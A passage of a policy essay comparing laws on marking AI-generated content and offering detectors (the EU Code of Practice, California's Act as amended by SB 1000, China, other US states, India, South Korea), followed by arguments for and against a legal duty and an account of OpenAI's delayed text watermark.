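The Code, by Bontcheva and colleagues, lets providers choose among three forms of detector. A provider can publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector, release software that people run on their own devices, or offer an online service that users in the EU can reach. The Code encourages providers to make downloadable software light enough for ordinary computers, but it does not require them to offer such software or to host an online service within the EU.

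Using an online detector means sending the suspicious item to the company, which could be a problem for a newspaper with a leaked document. The Code commits providers to use the upload only for detection, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and to delete it immediately afterwards. EU data protection law still applies if the file goes to a server abroad. Software that runs on the user's own computer avoids the problem. For a text watermark of the usual kind, though, the provider would have to give users the secret key or an equivalent, so companies have an obvious reason to prefer the online service.

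A provider may charge for its detector only if it has fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users, the detector is expensive to run, and one user sends an unusually large number of requests. The fee must be reasonable, and the provider can't charge or limit regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations. The university in the earlier example could therefore submit its 1,000 passages to any signatory's detector for free.

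Providers must give the general public access to the detector if the public may come across the system's output. For plain text, however, providers may restrict the watermark detector to approved users because its results may be misleading or carry low confidence. They must lift this restriction once more reliable methods have become the state of the art, but the Code sets no date.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which call for detection to be available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. That includes a reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a local news story. If the provider refuses this reader access to detection, it can cite the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have assessed as adequate. It can also argue that a reliable public detector for text isn't yet technically feasible. The reader can complain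 to a regulator, and signing the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. Until a regulator or court decides such a case, it is uncertain whether Article 50 gives an ordinary reader any right to check a text.

### What a result must contain

A detector's result must be easy to understand and state whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or another technique. Naming the technique is useful because a valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark in a short text. The provider may also show which parts of an item its system generated, but the Code suggests withholding this detail from lay users if it would confuse them.

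Users can download a signed copy of the result with the time of the check and a fingerprint of the item. An accused student could use the fingerprint to confirm that the university had checked the essay the student submitted. However, the Code doesn't require the result to include the detector's error rates. Providers must measure these and have the documentation ready for regulators, but a teacher looking at a positive result may have no way to tell how likely it is to be wrong.

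Marks can remain in content after the tool that detects them is gone. A provider that retires a detector must replace it with one that performs at least as well and still recognises older content. If the provider closes down without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the regulators. The public would then lose access, but investigators could still test old files.

Detecting generated content by its style stayed optional because the methods were immature, but the drafters saw it as a fallback for content that has lost its marks. A provider that offers this kind of detection may limit access to approved users until the methods improve.

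### Checking several companies at once

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also address the problem of having many separate detectors. This is easier for metadata, which already has an open standard. For watermarks, the Code offers several options. Companies can adopt a standard query method, so that one website can send a suspicious item to each provider's detector and interpret the results. They can add a publicly readable marker to the content that tells people which detector to use. They can also build a shared detector through a consortium open to any signatory, or use another equally effective arrangement.

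Running every detector on every item increases the chance of a false positive. If ten companies offer text detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will flag a text written entirely by a person. To bring the combined rate down to 1%, each company would have to lower its own to about 0.1%, and its detector would then miss more marked text. A signpost largely avoids this by sending the text to a single detector, but it has to survive copying and pasting as well as the watermark does. The Code mentions neither problem in its list of options, though it requires that the chosen arrangement not weaken the watermarks.

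### Deadlines and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, EU legislators used the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, to give providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output and make it detectable. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, estimated that this extension covered most of the chatbots and image generators people had used that summer.

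The extension applied only to Article 50(2). From August 2026, a chatbot launched in 2025 had to tell users that they were talking to an AI system, but its provider could leave the text unmarked until December. Providers also don't have to go back and mark content generated before 2 August. A large amount of AI-generated material from 2026 is therefore lawfully unmarked, and watermark detectors cannot identify it.

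The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Regulators must keep fines proportionate and may treat compliance with the Code as a mitigating factor.

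### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes the AI Office's role as limited, but the office does supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. It also supervises AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. If another business builds its own product on Claude, a national authority will normally supervise that product.

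Regulators could act against newly launched systems from 2 August, but providers of older systems could be fined for missing marks only from 2 December, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Byrne reported that same day that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. So in early December 2026, the power to punish a missing detector was only days old for most of the models people use.

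### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission listed 103 signatories to the provider section on 18 November 2026, up from the 82 that Indicator had counted. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council have also signed. Providers can be organisations other than AI laboratories, such as a public body that develops a chatbot and runs it under its own name.

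xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Their absence doesn't exempt them from Article 50 or show that they are breaking it. Google counts Apple and ElevenLabs among its partners on AI transparency tools, as Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, mentions.

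A company that doesn't sign the Code has to convince regulators that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission expects it to compare those methods with the Code's measures and explain the gaps. The Commission also says the company may receive more requests for information and face separate assessments by different national authorities. A non-signatory can therefore decline to offer a free public detector, but it will probably have to explain how people can detect its output without one.

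## What California, China and other jurisdictions require

California wrote a detector requirement into its statute, so the duty there does not have to be inferred from the word "detectable". The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), originally SB 942, required large providers to "make available an AI detection tool at no cost to the user". In 2025, AB 853 postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September 2026, then rewrote most of the providers' duties.

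The current wording, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), calls the detector a "disclosure verification tool". The new name suggests software that reads the provider's own marks rather than guessing from style. But the provider must still let people assess whether its system created or altered an item. If a picture has lost its marks, the tool has nothing to verify, and the Act doesn't specify whether the provider must then try another method, such as searching its logs.

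### Who must supply the tool

The original Act applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a two-person company that puts an image generator online for Californians now has the same duty as OpenAI to offer a detector. The company can't charge anyone to use the detector, whereas the EU's Code lets small providers charge very heavy users.

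A provider can direct people to someone else's tool instead of building one. That tool must comply with the Act and be able to read the provider's marks, and users must be able to find it easily from the provider's interface. A small company that uses standard C2PA metadata could probably rely on an existing C2PA reader. If it invented its own watermark, it would have to supply the reader too.

The Act used to exempt services offering only films, television, streaming, video games or interactive experiences that users don't generate. Only the exemption for video games remains, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

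SB 1000 also exempts assistive technology until 2029, after a campaign by Disability Rights California. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may use an AI voice in place of natural speech. The group objected that marking this speech as AI-generated would misdescribe words a person had composed, and could reveal that the speaker has a disability. From 2029 the hidden mark must indicate whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology. This addresses the first objection but arguably worsens the second, because anyone who checks a recording could learn that the speaker probably has a disability.

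### What the tool must accept, show and withhold

People must be able to upload an image, recording or video, or paste a link to one. They must also be able to use the tool without visiting the provider's website, for example through a programming interface. A newsroom could therefore build several companies' detectors into its own software and check a picture against all of them at once.

The tool must show any information it finds about the system that made the content or about the content's authenticity, unless that information can reasonably be linked to a particular user. It may reveal personal information only if the person concerned expressly consents. Before consenting, that person must be warned that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation. The original Act barred the tool from revealing any personal provenance data.

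The tool does not have to report what the Act calls minor modifications, which include cropping, resizing, sharpening, changes of colour or contrast, conversion to another format and the removal of background noise. California's list depends only on the technique, whereas the test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether an edit changes the meaning of the original. Using an AI system to crop a police officer out of a photograph of an arrest therefore counts as minor in California, even though it may change what viewers think happened.

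A provider can't collect or keep personal information from the tool's users, or from what they submit, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. It also can't require unnecessary personal information for access, so a company would have trouble justifying a request for a phone number. The original Act also barred providers from keeping submitted content longer than necessary, but SB 1000 replaced that rule with one that protects only personal information. A manufacturer that checks a leaked picture of an unreleased product therefore appears to have less protection than before, and less than under the EU's Code, whose signatories must delete uploads immediately.

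Providers must keep the tool open to the public but may impose reasonable limits on access to address "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of the AI system. SB 1000 also allows such limits to prevent malicious misuse of the tool, but does not use the word "demonstrable" there. How open the tools remain could depend on how strictly courts interpret "reasonable".

The Act sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Providers must collect users' feedback on how well the tool works and take relevant feedback into account when they try to improve it, but they don't have to publish test results.

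The legislature had heard the argument that detectors are unreliable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing that June, cites a letter from Oakland Privacy about a detector that had attributed parts of the US Constitution to AI. The committee answered that providers would only have to recognise their own output, and would know exactly what marks to look for. A provider running its system online could also keep a record of everything the system produced, perhaps as fingerprints, and compare uploads against it. This is a sound answer to Oakland Privacy's example, which involved a classifier, but neither method would identify an image that has lost its marks and been resized so that its fingerprint no longer matches.

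### The hidden mark and the missing label

Providers must put a hidden mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, in the images, audio and video their systems create or alter. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. The Assembly committee saw an advantage in the link because it is short enough to repeat many times within one picture, so some copies would survive cropping.

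The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as far as is technically feasible. It must also comply or be interoperable with widely recognised industry standards. No single technique described so far meets both requirements well, so most providers will probably combine C2PA metadata with a watermark, as OpenAI already does for images, or use a watermark that links to a standard record.

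Until September, providers also had to offer users the option of a visible label. SB 1000 removed this requirement. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that anything without one is authentic and anything with one is suspect, whether or not that is true. The committee's analysis of the bill, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), records an objection from the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which called visible labels the most accessible way for a consumer to tell where content came from.

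Becker's argument against relying on labels is reasonable, but it also applies to hidden marks, since people can just as easily misread a detector's failure to find one. The original duty was also mild, because users could decline the label. Removing it leaves Californians more dependent on the detector and on what platforms choose to display.

### Why California left out text

The Act does not require a mark in text or a tool for checking it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942 (Becker)* describes an early version of the bill that would have required a detector for text as well as images, audio and video.

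In TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker) Oppose as Amended* (2024), a coalition of industry groups objected that "there isn't a program that can watermark text", which made the requirement "impossible to comply with", and asked the legislature to delete it. The Assembly committee then removed the word "text" from the detector clause, explaining that "embedding disclosures into text is not yet feasible at scale". It also warned that a remaining phrase, "other digital content", might still include text. The final Act names only images, video and audio.

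TechNet's statement was wrong when the coalition made it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published a working method the year before, and OpenAI had already tested Aaronson's method. The committee's narrower point about scale was easier to defend, because Google did not publish its large Gemini test until later in 2024.

The committee's reason for leaving text out is much harder to defend now. In June 2026 it repeated, word for word, its 2024 statement that how to watermark text is "far less clear" than for images and video. By the time SB 1000 became law, the EU's duty to mark text had applied to new systems for two months and Anthropic had announced its watermark. A legislator could still argue that text detectors are too unreliable for public use, but the committee gave a different reason.

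Senator Josh Becker's office nevertheless presents the California and European rules as a match. Its *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes Bontcheva and the two other chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules, who credit California's Act with an "instrumental role" in their work and call the European rules "aligned" with it. That holds for images, audio and video, but California's Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't help a magazine editor who suspects that a short story was generated by AI.

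### Penalties and who can sue

A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a provider that went a year without a detector would owe about $1.8 million. That is far below the EU's maximum fine and small for a company with billions in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up. A provider that falsely claims the exemption for assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 a day.

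Only California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can bring a case, and if they win, the violator pays their legal fees. Someone harmed by a deepfake can't use the Act to sue a provider for failing to offer a detector, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms. SB 1000 ends any case filed before it took effect if the conduct is lawful under the new rules. For example, a provider that offered no visible label in August 2026 no longer faces liability for that under the Act.

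### Platforms from 2027 and cameras from 2028

The Assembly committee described California's approach as a three-step plan: label AI-generated content as fake, label recordings from real devices as real, and make platforms display the labels. Providers' marks and detectors belong to the first step. The other two steps are meant to reach people who would never think to use a detector.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data. The rule covers social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million unique monthly users. AB 853 introduced these duties, and AB 2713, another law of 30 September 2026, reworded them. According to the text CalMatters reproduces, a platform must show whether provenance data identifies an item as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device, and must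 name the system or device. It must also let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download. It can't knowingly remove the data from content that people upload or download, as far as is technically feasible.

These duties apply only to data that follows, or works with, widely adopted standards. When AB 853 passed, providers had a looser obligation and could have met it with marks that platforms had no duty to read. Becker cited this gap as a reason for SB 1000, which now requires providers' marks to be compatible with industry standards.

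A smaller gap remains when, for example, someone posts a screenshot of an AI-generated picture. The C2PA record is gone, but a proprietary watermark may still be there. Unless that watermark works with a widely adopted standard, the platform doesn't have to look for it, and a suspicious viewer would have to check the picture with the provider's own detector.

California's requirements take effect last for camera makers. Devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must by default mark photographs, recordings and videos with the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The rule also covers phones and voice recorders. It applies only as far as marking is technically feasible and compatible with the standards. The marks should eventually give photographers evidence that a picture came from a camera, but older devices will remain in use for years,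 so a missing mark will prove little.

### China makes the platform do the checking

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before California's. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in English translation, distinguishes "explicit" labels that users can perceive from "implicit" ones in the file's data. The measures require explicit labels from the kinds of service listed in an earlier regulation on synthetic media. For a text, this could be a notice at the beginning, middle or end.

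Providers must also put hidden information in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The accompanying national standard also applies to providers that serve the public through programming interfaces, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

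Platforms that distribute content must then check each file's metadata and tell their users what they find, with wording that depends on the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell users |
|---|---|
| Metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

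The measures do not require providers or platforms to give the public a detector. Chinese users see the platform's conclusion but have no legal right to a tool for checking it.

China's approach may work better than a Californian- or European-style detector for someone scrolling through videos, because the warning appears even if the viewer suspects nothing. But it offers little to people who encounter the content elsewhere, such as a teacher marking an essay or an editor reading a submission.

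China's labelling system is also weak for text that people copy from a chatbot. The required hidden mark is in the file's metadata, so it is lost when someone pastes an answer into a post. The measures forbid malicious removal of labels and require users to declare AI-generated content when they post it. If a user ignores both rules, the platform can rely only on "other traces", which for plain text usually means judging the style. The platform could therefore attach a public notice of suspected AI generation to a person's own writing because it resembles a chatbot's, and the measures contain no procedure for contesting the notice.

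A provider may also supply content without a visible label at a user's request, if its service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Those logs could help investigators trace a deceptive video, but they are not open to the public.

### Other American states drop or blur the detector

Washington began with California's model, but a committee amendment removed the requirement to make a detection tool available to users, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report*. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) describes the remaining duty, which is to include provenance data in images, video and audio where this is commercially and technically reasonable. The duty applies from 1 February 2027 to providers with more than a million monthly users,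 and only the Attorney General can enforce it.

Under Washington's law, provenance data must "allow a user to assess" whether the provider's system made the content, but the provider does not have to offer a detector. Users will therefore need marks that other software can read, so the law probably favours open standards such as C2PA over private watermarks. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* describes Washington's provenance requirements as the same as California's and Utah's, but California does require providers to offer a detector.

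During the hearings, opponents and some neutral witnesses warned Washington's legislators that California was already reconsidering the law they were copying. California was indeed reconsidering it, but kept the detector requirement.

According to Orrick's summary, Utah law requires a "detectable" hidden mark in images, audio and video. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 276* requires large platforms to detect, disclose and preserve provenance data. Bloomberg Law reports that Utah, unlike California, protects companies that put reasonable safeguards in place.

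Connecticut has come closest to the AI Act's wording. It requires synthetic content to be marked and detectable as synthetic when consumers first encounter it, according to Best Law Firms' *State AI Regulation Continues to Tighten in Utah, Iowa, Connecticut and Colorado*. Neither wording settles whether the public must have a detection tool. New York's legislature had passed a similar measure by June 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it when Pluribus News reported on it.

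The US has no federal equivalent of California's law. In August 2026, Morgan Lewis described federal efforts as still in their early stages. In 2024, TechNet's coalition asked California to wait for standards from the US Department of Commerce under an executive order by President Biden, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### India and South Korea

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026 to cover synthetic audio, images and video that look or sound real. Services that create such content must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. As in China, platforms are responsible for checking. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer.

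South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a service uses generative AI and to label its output, including text. Neither South Korea nor China requires providers to offer the public a detector.

| Jurisdiction | Marking | Labelling | Detector | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Deployers label deepfakes and some published text | Output must be "detectable"; the Code adds a free tool | Yes |
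| California | Required | No duty on providers; platforms show provenance from 2027 | Free public tool required | No |
| Washington, from February 2027 | Required where reasonable | None | None | No |
| Utah | Required | Platforms disclose provenance | Mark must be "detectable" | No |
| China | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Providers, platforms and users | No public tool; platforms check | Yes |
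| India | Metadata where feasible | Services and large platforms | No public tool; large platforms check | No |
| South Korea | Possible as a form of label | Required | None | Yes |

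## The case for a legal duty

Before the EU or California had passed its law, twelve researchers proposed a stricter rule. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for a model's output before releasing the model to the public, and that anyone should then be able to use the detector for free. The twelve included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Dino Pedreschi later became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code.

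Under current laws, a provider that launches a model without a detector risks a fine. The 2023 proposal would bar the provider from launching the model until it had shown that its detector worked, rather than leaving a regulator to discover a faulty detector later.

### What the proposal would require

The rule would cover large general-purpose models that their developers intend for public use. The group first proposed it only for models that advance the state of the art, in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), a July report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.

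A business that builds a product on someone else's model would not have to offer its own detector, because the original developer's would still work on the product's output. Regulators would therefore have fewer companies to supervise than under the AI Act, which can treat such a business as a provider.

Knott and colleagues wanted the law to state the goal and let companies choose the method. A watermark or a search of the company's private log could qualify, and they thought the log search deserved more attention. They imagined a result like a plagiarism checker's, giving the probability that the model wrote the text, with a confidence interval, and marking the passages in a long document that it most likely wrote. For a very short text, the tool might give no result. A teacher would learn more from this than from a result under the Code, which doesn't have to include any measure of error.

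The proposal sets no maximum error rate. Its authors expected evasion to improve, so they asked for a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context" and left the figures to whoever interprets the law. Because AI-generated text is hard to detect, a strict regulator could keep every new chatbot off the market, while a lenient one could approve a detector that misses most edited text. The AI Act requires only what is technically feasible, which avoids blocking releases but may let weak detectors through.

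On cost, they suggested that small companies could build on open-source detectors, governments could fund research, and companies could earn advertising revenue from the free tools. They also wanted policymakers to consider the burden of having no detector, such as the hours teachers spend checking essays by other means.

### Precedents

The closest precedent in the July report is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI published a restricted version in February, a larger one in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it worked with outside partners to study how people might misuse the model and whether anyone could detect its text. Classifiers were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell to as low as 74% when someone had adapted the full model to a particular subject.

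OpenAI never made a working detector a formal condition of releasing GPT-2, and it doubted that automatic detection would remain possible as models improved. It didn't repeat the staged release for GPT-3 or its successors. GPT-2 is a good precedent for testing detection before release, but it also shows how easily a company can abandon a safeguard that no law requires.

Knott and colleagues also considered whether countries competing for the AI market would accept such a rule. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and the widely supported ban on human cloning as evidence that states can agree to restrain a valuable technology, though they expected a full international agreement to be difficult. The nuclear comparison is weak because, as Aaronson observed in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, inspectors can try to track the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb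 needs, but nobody can track software in the same way.

A treaty has so far been less necessary than the report assumed, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts its system on the EU market. The report's prediction that a duty would make companies compete over detection methods looks sound, since OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all published new text watermarks in 2026.

### Why companies might not act on their own

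The argument for a legal duty starts with a prediction by Knott and colleagues that classifiers would fail as AI writing became more human, leaving developers as the only source of a reliable signal. That prediction has not held up well. According to an account of the commercial classifier Pangram, quoted by a reader of Aaronson's blog, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because their training only taught them to imitate the range of human writing. Developers have since trained models to favor some ways of writing, and Pangram detects the resulting patterns.

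Developers can still offer evidence that Pangram can't. With a keyed watermark, a company can calculate how often unmarked text would test positive by chance, whatever the author's style. The makers of a classifier such as Pangram have to estimate its false positive rate from samples of human writing, which may not include anyone who writes like the student being checked.

Most people who need this evidence aren't the developer's customers. They include teachers marking essays, employers reading contractors' reports and patients wondering whether a doctor checked some written advice. Knott and colleagues compare the duty to food labelling, where consumers have no universal right to know every ingredient, but their needs in particular settings justify requiring producers to supply information. Their case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because a shopper can refuse to buy unlabelled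 food, but a teacher who receives a ChatGPT essay isn't buying anything from OpenAI and so has no such option.

Some customers want watermarks. Mahesh Balan, commenting on Aaronson's post, described a plan at Claremont Graduate University to watermark the output of a model it runs for its students, so that staff could check that students had used this model and not another. Customers like these can get a watermark without a law, but most people who want to pass off a chatbot's work as their own would prefer output without one.

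A company that marks its text alone risks losing users to its rivals. Suppose two chatbots have equal shares of the market, and a company that marks alone would lose 15% of its use to the other but earn goodwill worth 5%. If both mark, each gains 5%. But a company whose rival marks would gain 15% by not marking, instead of 5% by marking, and a company whose rival doesn't mark would lose a net 10% by marking. Both companies therefore leave their text unmarked, even though both would be better off if both marked it.

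A law that binds both companies would solve this problem, provided users couldn't switch to a third chatbot that doesn't mark its output. Aaronson had hoped California would solve it, but the state left text out of its law.

### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

In a November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that OpenAI had a working prototype of his watermark and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He hoped OpenAI would include it in future GPT models. OpenAI announced its text watermark for ChatGPT almost four years later, in October 2026.

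At the time, Aaronson thought companies might adopt watermarks voluntarily, as search engines had agreed to respect robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask them not to index pages. He expected any company that wanted to look responsible to include a watermark if it was cheap and didn't reduce quality. He added that some safety measures only make sense while a few companies are years ahead of everyone else, and might otherwise require government regulation.

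In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's watermark had been ready for about a year and that staff had debated it for about two years. OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* reproduces the article's opening, in which an insider says that releasing the tool is "just a matter of pressing a button". According to BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024), the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text, and OpenAI had found no effect on quality. That figure is hard to interpret without a text length or a false positive rate, and it is well above what OpenAI now reports for textGrain on short passages.

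Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024 - Link Blog*, quotes the Journal on two surveys OpenAI ran in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users believed such technology would lead to false accusations, and almost three in ten expected to use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a competitor didn't.

That last question describes the situation in which, according to the competition argument, a company would lose business. The answers don't show how many people would use ChatGPT less if every chatbot had a watermark, or how many respondents would have done what they said. Willison concluded that with several capable models on the market, watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for the companies.

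OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it said that determined users could easily get around the watermark and that it could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It also considered images and audio more urgent than text, and warned that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. At a rate of one in 10,000, for example, a detector would wrongly flag 100,000 of a billion unmarked texts.

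A company with no competitors could have had all of these concerns. Aaronson says OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about customers leaving for a chatbot without a watermark, though he had a stake in the release of the watermark he designed. Competition was probably an important reason for the delay, but these accounts don't show that OpenAI would have released the watermark if it had had no competitors.

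OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is better evidence for a legal duty, because the company could have marked ChatGPT's text everywhere but did so only where the law required it. On 5 October it announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the watermark covers eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that business customers who use the models through its programming interface can opt in anywhere. OpenAI still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

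Anthropic also cites the AI Act as its reason for watermarking Claude's text, but it does so worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. An American teacher may therefore benefit from a European law when a student uses Claude but not ChatGPT. Anthropic is still evaluating other approaches, so this benefit may not last.

### What companies have done without a law

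Google had a watermark for Gemini's text by August 2024, two years before Article 50 applied, which suggests that companies will sometimes mark text without a law forcing them to. But Google tightly restricted who could check for the watermark. Aaronson writes that this made it of limited use to academics who wanted to know whether their students were cheating.

Students have little reason to leave Gemini over a watermark that teachers can't read. Google's decision to watermark Gemini's text therefore shows that a company may mark its output when the commercial risk is small, but not that it would voluntarily take the greater risk of offering a public detector. The AI Act hasn't fully solved this problem, since OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detector first.

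Companies have gone further with images. OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3 in early 2024. That May, it invited research laboratories and journalism nonprofits to apply for access to an image classifier. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images made without AI. It also attributed 5–10% of images from other companies' models to DALL·E 3. When OpenAI opened a public verification tool for images in May 2026, it had long known that the EU's duty was coming, though the duty had not yet taken effect.

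### What people would use detectors for

Teachers are the most obvious beneficiaries of a legal duty. Education Week (2024) reported that most teachers in a Center for Democracy & Technology survey had used a detector, and that schools were increasingly disciplining students over AI. Detectors from AI developers could replace some of the checks teachers use now with better evidence. Victor Lee of Stanford told the magazine that detection tools are fallible and that a wrong accusation is very serious. A watermark doesn't remove this danger, because a student may have used AI only to translate the essay.

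In *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Alistair Knott argues that AI-generated content can escape the institutions that hold newspapers accountable, such as codes of conduct, reputations and libel laws. He also worries about volume, since one person can now produce far more material than before. His examples include a robocall with a fake Joe Biden voice that reached an estimated 5,000 to 25,000 people in New Hampshire. One objection is that a detector checks where content came from, not whether it is true. Knott accepts that fake news doesn't come only from AI, and a newsroom would still have to check the facts in a human-written story.

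Detectors may be more useful to social media platforms looking for coordinated campaigns. One short comment has too few words to test, but a platform can test many together. With the green list, a 20-token comment containing 12 green tokens has a *z* of only 0.9. A hundred of these comments contain 1,200 green tokens where chance would produce about 1,000, and *z* rises to 8.9. The platform would have to choose the accounts by something other than their scores, such as their registration dates, because a group chosen for its high scores would look suspicious even if people had written everything. The campaign would also have to use a model with a watermark, which a well-funded propaganda operation can avoid.

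Fraud is a harder case. The July report suggests that police could use detectors against phishing and impersonation, but someone who believes an email is from the bank won't think to check it. An email provider could check messages automatically, but most are short, which makes detection harder, and criminals have good reason to choose a model that doesn't mark its output.

AI companies could use detectors themselves. Training a model repeatedly on its own output can degrade it, a problem known as model collapse, and watermarks would help developers filter such text out. Companies might watermark their text without a law if this were valuable enough, but rivals get much of the benefit, so each company has less reason to pay for it than the industry as a whole does. To filter its training data this way, a developer would also need access to its rivals' detectors for an enormous number of documents.

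### Catching careless users

Aaronson argues that most of the harmful uses of a language model he could think of require hiding the model's involvement. A single watermark therefore makes plagiarism, mass propaganda and impersonation of someone's writing style harder. He concedes that people can defeat the watermark with enough effort, but inserting or deleting a few words won't remove it, so it can still catch people who make little effort. He recommends *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for the case that watermarks do more good than harm despite this weakness.

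Suppose 1,000 students hand in ChatGPT essays and 700 of them barely edit the text. A detector that catches 80% of those 700 essays would find 560 cases of cheating, even if it missed all of the other 300. Schools supervise exams even though some students still manage to cheat, and it would be odd to hold detectors to a stricter standard.

The weakness in this argument is that some of the 700 will switch to another model or take more care once they know their school checks for watermarks. The school may then punish mainly those who know least about detection. The argument is also weakest for the most serious harms. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson calls cheating probably the most common use of language models but considers Russian propaganda a more serious worry. A state intelligence service is much less likely than a student to paste in a chatbot's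 answer unchanged.

Danylo Yakymenko similarly objected in the comments on Aaronson's post that watermarks don't stop real criminals. He added that outside education and sport, people should judge work by its results, not by the tools used to make it. That is reasonable for a software manual, but it doesn't help an editor whose readers expect a personal essay to describe something that happened to its author.

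## The case against a legal duty

In an essay of 20 August 2026, Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, traces the EU's marking rule to early fears that deepfakes would fool people, which he calls "largely overhyped". In his view, people have correctly called out most AI-altered content. He thinks the bigger problem is that people caught misbehaving on genuine video claim it is a deepfake, though this usually fails.

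Masnick worries about how the rule will affect people who use AI reasonably, as he does to help review and edit his articles, though he doesn't mind if it makes life harder for cheats. A watermark reduces all these uses to one question, "did this use AI at all", and anyone hostile to AI can now use a detector to accuse reasonable users.

Many of the people the rule is meant to catch can avoid it. Edwards, an honorary professor at Glasgow University, expects in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that ordinary people will accept automatic marks, while the unscrupulous will evade them and free-speech enthusiasts will move to services without them. Edwards compares the rule to the "hopeless history" of mandatory labels on spam.

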